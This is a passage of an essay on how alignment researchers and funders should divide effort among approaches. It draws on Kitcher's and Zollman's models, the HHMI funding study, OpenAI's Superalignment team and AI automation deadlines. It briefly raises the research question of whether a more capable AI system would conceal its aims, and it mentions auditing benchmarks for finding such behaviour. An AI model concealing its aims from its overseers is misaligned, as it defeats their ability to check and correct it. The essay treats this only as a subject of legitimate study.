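Suppose that settling the dispute is worth half as much as having backed the right theory from the start. At odds of 51 to 49, researchers should divide between the theories if p is above 4 per cent, but at 60 to 40 they should do so only if p is above 40 per cent. So the case for spreading out is very strong when a field is nearly undecided, and weakens quickly as one theory becomes more likely than the other.

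### Why would anyone work on B?

Researchers who each choose the approach more likely to succeed will all choose A. Kitcher found that more selfish researchers might serve the field better. Suppose each approach that works earns a prize, awarded at random to one of the people working on it. As A becomes crowded, each person's chance of the prize falls, until some would do better on B. With the numbers above, nobody gains by switching once 79 people are on A and 21 on B. The field then succeeds 56 per cent of the time, close to the best possible.

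Ambition spreads researchers less well if an approach needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers methods whose chance of success rises slowly with the first few people and faster after that. Suppose both approaches follow his curve and reach their full potential with 20 people. Someone who leaves a crowd of 100 on A gives up a 0.5 per cent chance of a prize for a chance of about 0.15 per cent on B. If a laboratory of 20 moves together, each member's chance rises to 1 per cent. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory heads who can take a whole group with them. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction as a group, although it moved towards measurable work.

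Ngo advises newcomers to follow the research bets they believe in. If they disagree about which bets are good, some will work on B, so this advice could produce a similar spread without prizes. But their opinions may not match the split that would help the field most. If 98 out of 100 favour A, only two will work on B, which may be too few to make progress. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and thinks a field sometimes needs people to work on ideas that they and their colleagues consider less likely. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having a few people like him.

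A shared metric can undo all of this, even if it is accurate. Suppose the score measures each approach's chance of success perfectly, and employers hire for whichever approach scores higher. With 50 people on each, A scores 46 per cent and B 18 per cent. Every new job then goes to A, people leave B, and B's score falls further. Once everyone has left B, the field's chance of success is 50 per cent instead of 57. The score was accurate for both approaches throughout, so this isn't Goodhart's law. The mistake is using the score to pick one approach for everybody, when it should only influence how many people work on each. If the score measures progress only on A, people leave B even faster. Accuracy tables helped to narrow machine learning in a somewhat similar way.

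Marks's auditing score is less likely to do this than a score tied to one method, because a tool based on any theory can compete on it. But a theory may take years to develop before it produces a tool to enter. A funder could use the score to choose among auditing tools and set aside a fixed share of money for work that the score can't yet measure.

AI agents also change the best split, because they are much better at raising scores than at open-ended research. Suppose agents supply the equivalent of 100 people on A and can't help with B. The agents then achieve almost everything A can offer, and about 86 of the 100 human researchers should work on B. This argument for moving people to other work gets stronger the more convincingly Anthropic's agents raise alignment metrics.

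### Can researchers share too much?

A field can also abandon an approach because everyone sees the same discouraging evidence. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example of four medical researchers who think a new treatment has a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance, respectively, of being better than the current one. Each uses the treatment she thinks better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get slightly disappointing results, which would occur 40 per cent of the time if it were better and 60 per cent if it were worse.

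By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. If she hears about both results, her odds fall to

1.94 × (2/3)² = 0.86

which is a probability of 46 per cent, so she goes back to the current treatment. The other three do the same. Using the current treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If she had known only her own result, she would still have favoured the new treatment at 56 per cent and tried it again. Two disappointing results in a row would happen 16 per cent of the time, so this is not a freak accident.

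Zollman simulated communities of up to about ten people, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In some, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, people sat in a ring and saw only their own and their two neighbours' results. The ring took longer to settle on the better treatment but did so more often, because a run of bad luck discouraged only the people nearby.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations with other numbers and found the ring's advantage in only a small range of cases. The simulations therefore give only limited support to a field of independent thinkers who take little notice of one another. Zollman's two treatments were extremely hard to tell apart, since one worked 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage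 shrinks to less than two percentage points if the better treatment works 51 per cent of the time, and disappears at 52.5 per cent.

Larger communities gain little from isolation, even on the hardest version. With 100 researchers, those who shared everything reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. Those in a ring always reached it, but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that isolation helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the theories perform almost equally well, and that otherwise it just slows everyone down.

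Much of alignment research falls outside this range. AuditBench, for example, ran enough audits to separate the best tools clearly from the default agent, and researchers who can collect that much data have no reason to hide it from one another. A question such as whether a much more capable system would conceal its aims looks more like Zollman's hard case, since only a few teams work on it and each experiment reveals little. But the researchers in his model get noisy evidence about the right treatment, while alignment researchers often can't be sure that an experiment on a current model bears on the question at all. Seeing fewer such experiments wouldn't help them.

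Even in the hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies. Some researchers can stubbornly keep testing an unpopular theory while they read everyone else's results, or the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects anything. Honesty steering did poorly at first on AuditBench, but other researchers later improved it greatly on some models, which shows why stubbornness can be useful. Google DeepMind's time limit on undirected exploration discourages such persistence, although it would not stop anyone from continuing with a method that already has a good test.

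Sharing results also protects a field from people who want a particular answer. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model in which some participants try to win others over to their view regardless of the evidence. Better-connected communities did better in that model. Many alignment researchers work for companies that profit if their models appear safe, which is a practical reason to publish results.

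Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that strong initial beliefs can preserve variety as well as isolation can. But when he combined the two, the researchers in his model never agreed. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that methods of keeping researchers on different approaches can do harm if they prevent the quick adoption of a successful theory. Ngo is right to want newcomers to pursue their own ideas for a while, but the field also needs a way to end some of those efforts. A shared test can help if researchers use it once each approach has had a fair trial.

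### Biologists who were free to fail

Real researchers, unlike simulated ones, have careers to worry about. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives shorter grants for defined projects and is less forgiving about renewing them.

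HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would mostly reflect who was picked. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to award winners whose earlier records suggested that HHMI was likely to choose them. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments, which removes the effect of any constant difference in ability between the groups.

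They estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, papers that were cited less than the least cited work of their earlier careers. Flops therefore increased roughly in line with total output, while the biggest successes increased much faster. The investigators moved into new topics more than the comparison group did.

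This is the best evidence that freedom and patience can improve research, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. HHMI's judges may have seen promise that publication records don't show, and chosen people whose best work was about to appear. Weighting by past records can't correct for that. The appointment also brings money and prestige, and scientists may cite a paper more because its author is famous. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that Azoulay was unsure whether the model would work on a larger scale, since HHMI funds a narrow elite.

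The study also doesn't compare having a progress metric with having none, because NIH reviewers judge proposals and past results without a single score for which biology is best. It is evidence against short review cycles and narrow promises, both of which a funder could avoid while still using a metric. It somewhat supports Ngo's view on how to treat proven researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about newcomers, whom neither HHMI nor the early-career awards would have chosen yet.

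### Who sets the proportions?

Kitcher's model assumes a ruler who decides what every scientist does. Real funders have much less control, and Bedessem (2018) notes in *The division of cognitive labor* that critics have faulted models like Kitcher's for ignoring how science is funded. It is still unclear whether these models can guide policy.

Alignment funders have invited several kinds of work. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical research in 21 areas. The areas included interpretability benchmarks, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and new long-shot ideas for aligning superintelligence. That July, the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that also invited theoretical work in fields such as complexity theory and game theory.

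Listing research areas doesn't determine how funding is divided among them, however. If 200 people apply to run experiments and five apply to develop new theories, most of the money will go to experiments even if the funder values both equally. A funder who wanted 20 per cent of the effort to go to neglected approaches would probably have to reserve the money and look for people to use it. AI companies also make this choice when they assign staff and computing power, and the largest public commitment of that kind came with a deadline.

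### Four years to align superintelligence

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike co-led the team, and the company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have many copies work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI gave "increasingly useful metrics for progress" as one reason for optimism.

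Even so, Leike did not think the work was mostly a matter of raising scores. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that AI systems would become good at running experiments through ordinary progress in machine learning. His team's job was to automate the harder part, including deciding which experiments to run. He said this part mattered a lot because alignment was still "so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

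A simple calculation shows why he wanted to automate nearly everything. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

Automating 99 per cent of the work would make research 100 times as fast. If experiments took up 80 per cent of the work and AI did only those, research would be five times as fast, and people would spend all their time deciding what to do next.

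OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The team had lasted ten months, which is too short to learn much about whether a four-year deadline is good for research. Its researchers introduced a metric called "performance gap recovered", which Anthropic's agents later optimised.

OpenAI now has a different deadline. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that its chief executive had set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has met the first target by its own measurements and is making strong progress towards the second, now due in March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would set its own research questions. The new target therefore covers the harder part of Leike's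 plan, but it applies to AI research in general, with alignment as one of its uses.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people still do most of this part. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, but high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that measures such as the amount of code written are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

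### What should researchers do if time is short?

One answer is to concentrate on work that is already producing measurable results. Kitcher's model supports this up to a point. Suppose that the numbers for A and B describe four years of work, and that two people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for two. With less time, the best split changes:

| Time available | Best number on A, out of 100 | Chance that at least one approach works |
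|---|---|---|
| Four years | 64 | 57% |
| Two years | 77 | 48% |
| One year | 100 | 36% |

With a year left, everyone can still do useful work on A, so nobody should work on B. A deadline also favors measurable work, because researchers find out sooner if it is failing and can switch to something else. But A is just the approach with the better prospects, which may not be the measurable one. AI agents may also do much of the measurable work, which would free people to work on other approaches even with little time left.

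The opposite answer is that a deadline favours long shots, because small improvements to existing methods won't be enough by then. Whether it does depends on the current chance of success. On Rohin Shah's logistic curve, the same small improvement adds 2.5 percentage points when that chance is 50 per cent, but only about 0.1 when it is 1 per cent. A long shot with a 2 per cent chance of solving the whole problem adds 1 point in the first case, which is less than the small improvement adds, and almost 2 points in the second, which is about 20 times more. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is should therefore also disagree about how to spend the remaining time, even if they agree about every research project. A long shot also has to be able to succeed before the deadline, which rules out a theory that needs 15 years if only two remain.

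Others conclude that AI development should slow down. In the example, having four years instead of one raises the chance of success from 36 to 57 per cent, even if nobody knows which approach is better. Hiring four times as many researchers would have the same effect in the model, but probably not in practice, because some ideas depend on earlier ones and newcomers take time to train. Delay would also postpone whatever good the technology would do, and a company that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor overtake it.

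Whether a slowdown is necessary depends partly on whether automation helps alignment as much as it helps AI development. Leike argued to Filan that it would help alignment more, because alignment had far fewer people. This would be true if both fields received similar numbers of AI agents, but if each received them in proportion to its staff or budget, alignment would stay as far behind as before. By September 2026 OpenAI was warning that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

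OpenAI had already restricted some of that work, and its figures show how hard a partial slowdown is to achieve. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for training runs on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers' extra work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI suggests that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what to do with computing power that new restrictions free up. A company could commit in advance to giving that power to alignment researchers, who would then gain resources as well as time.
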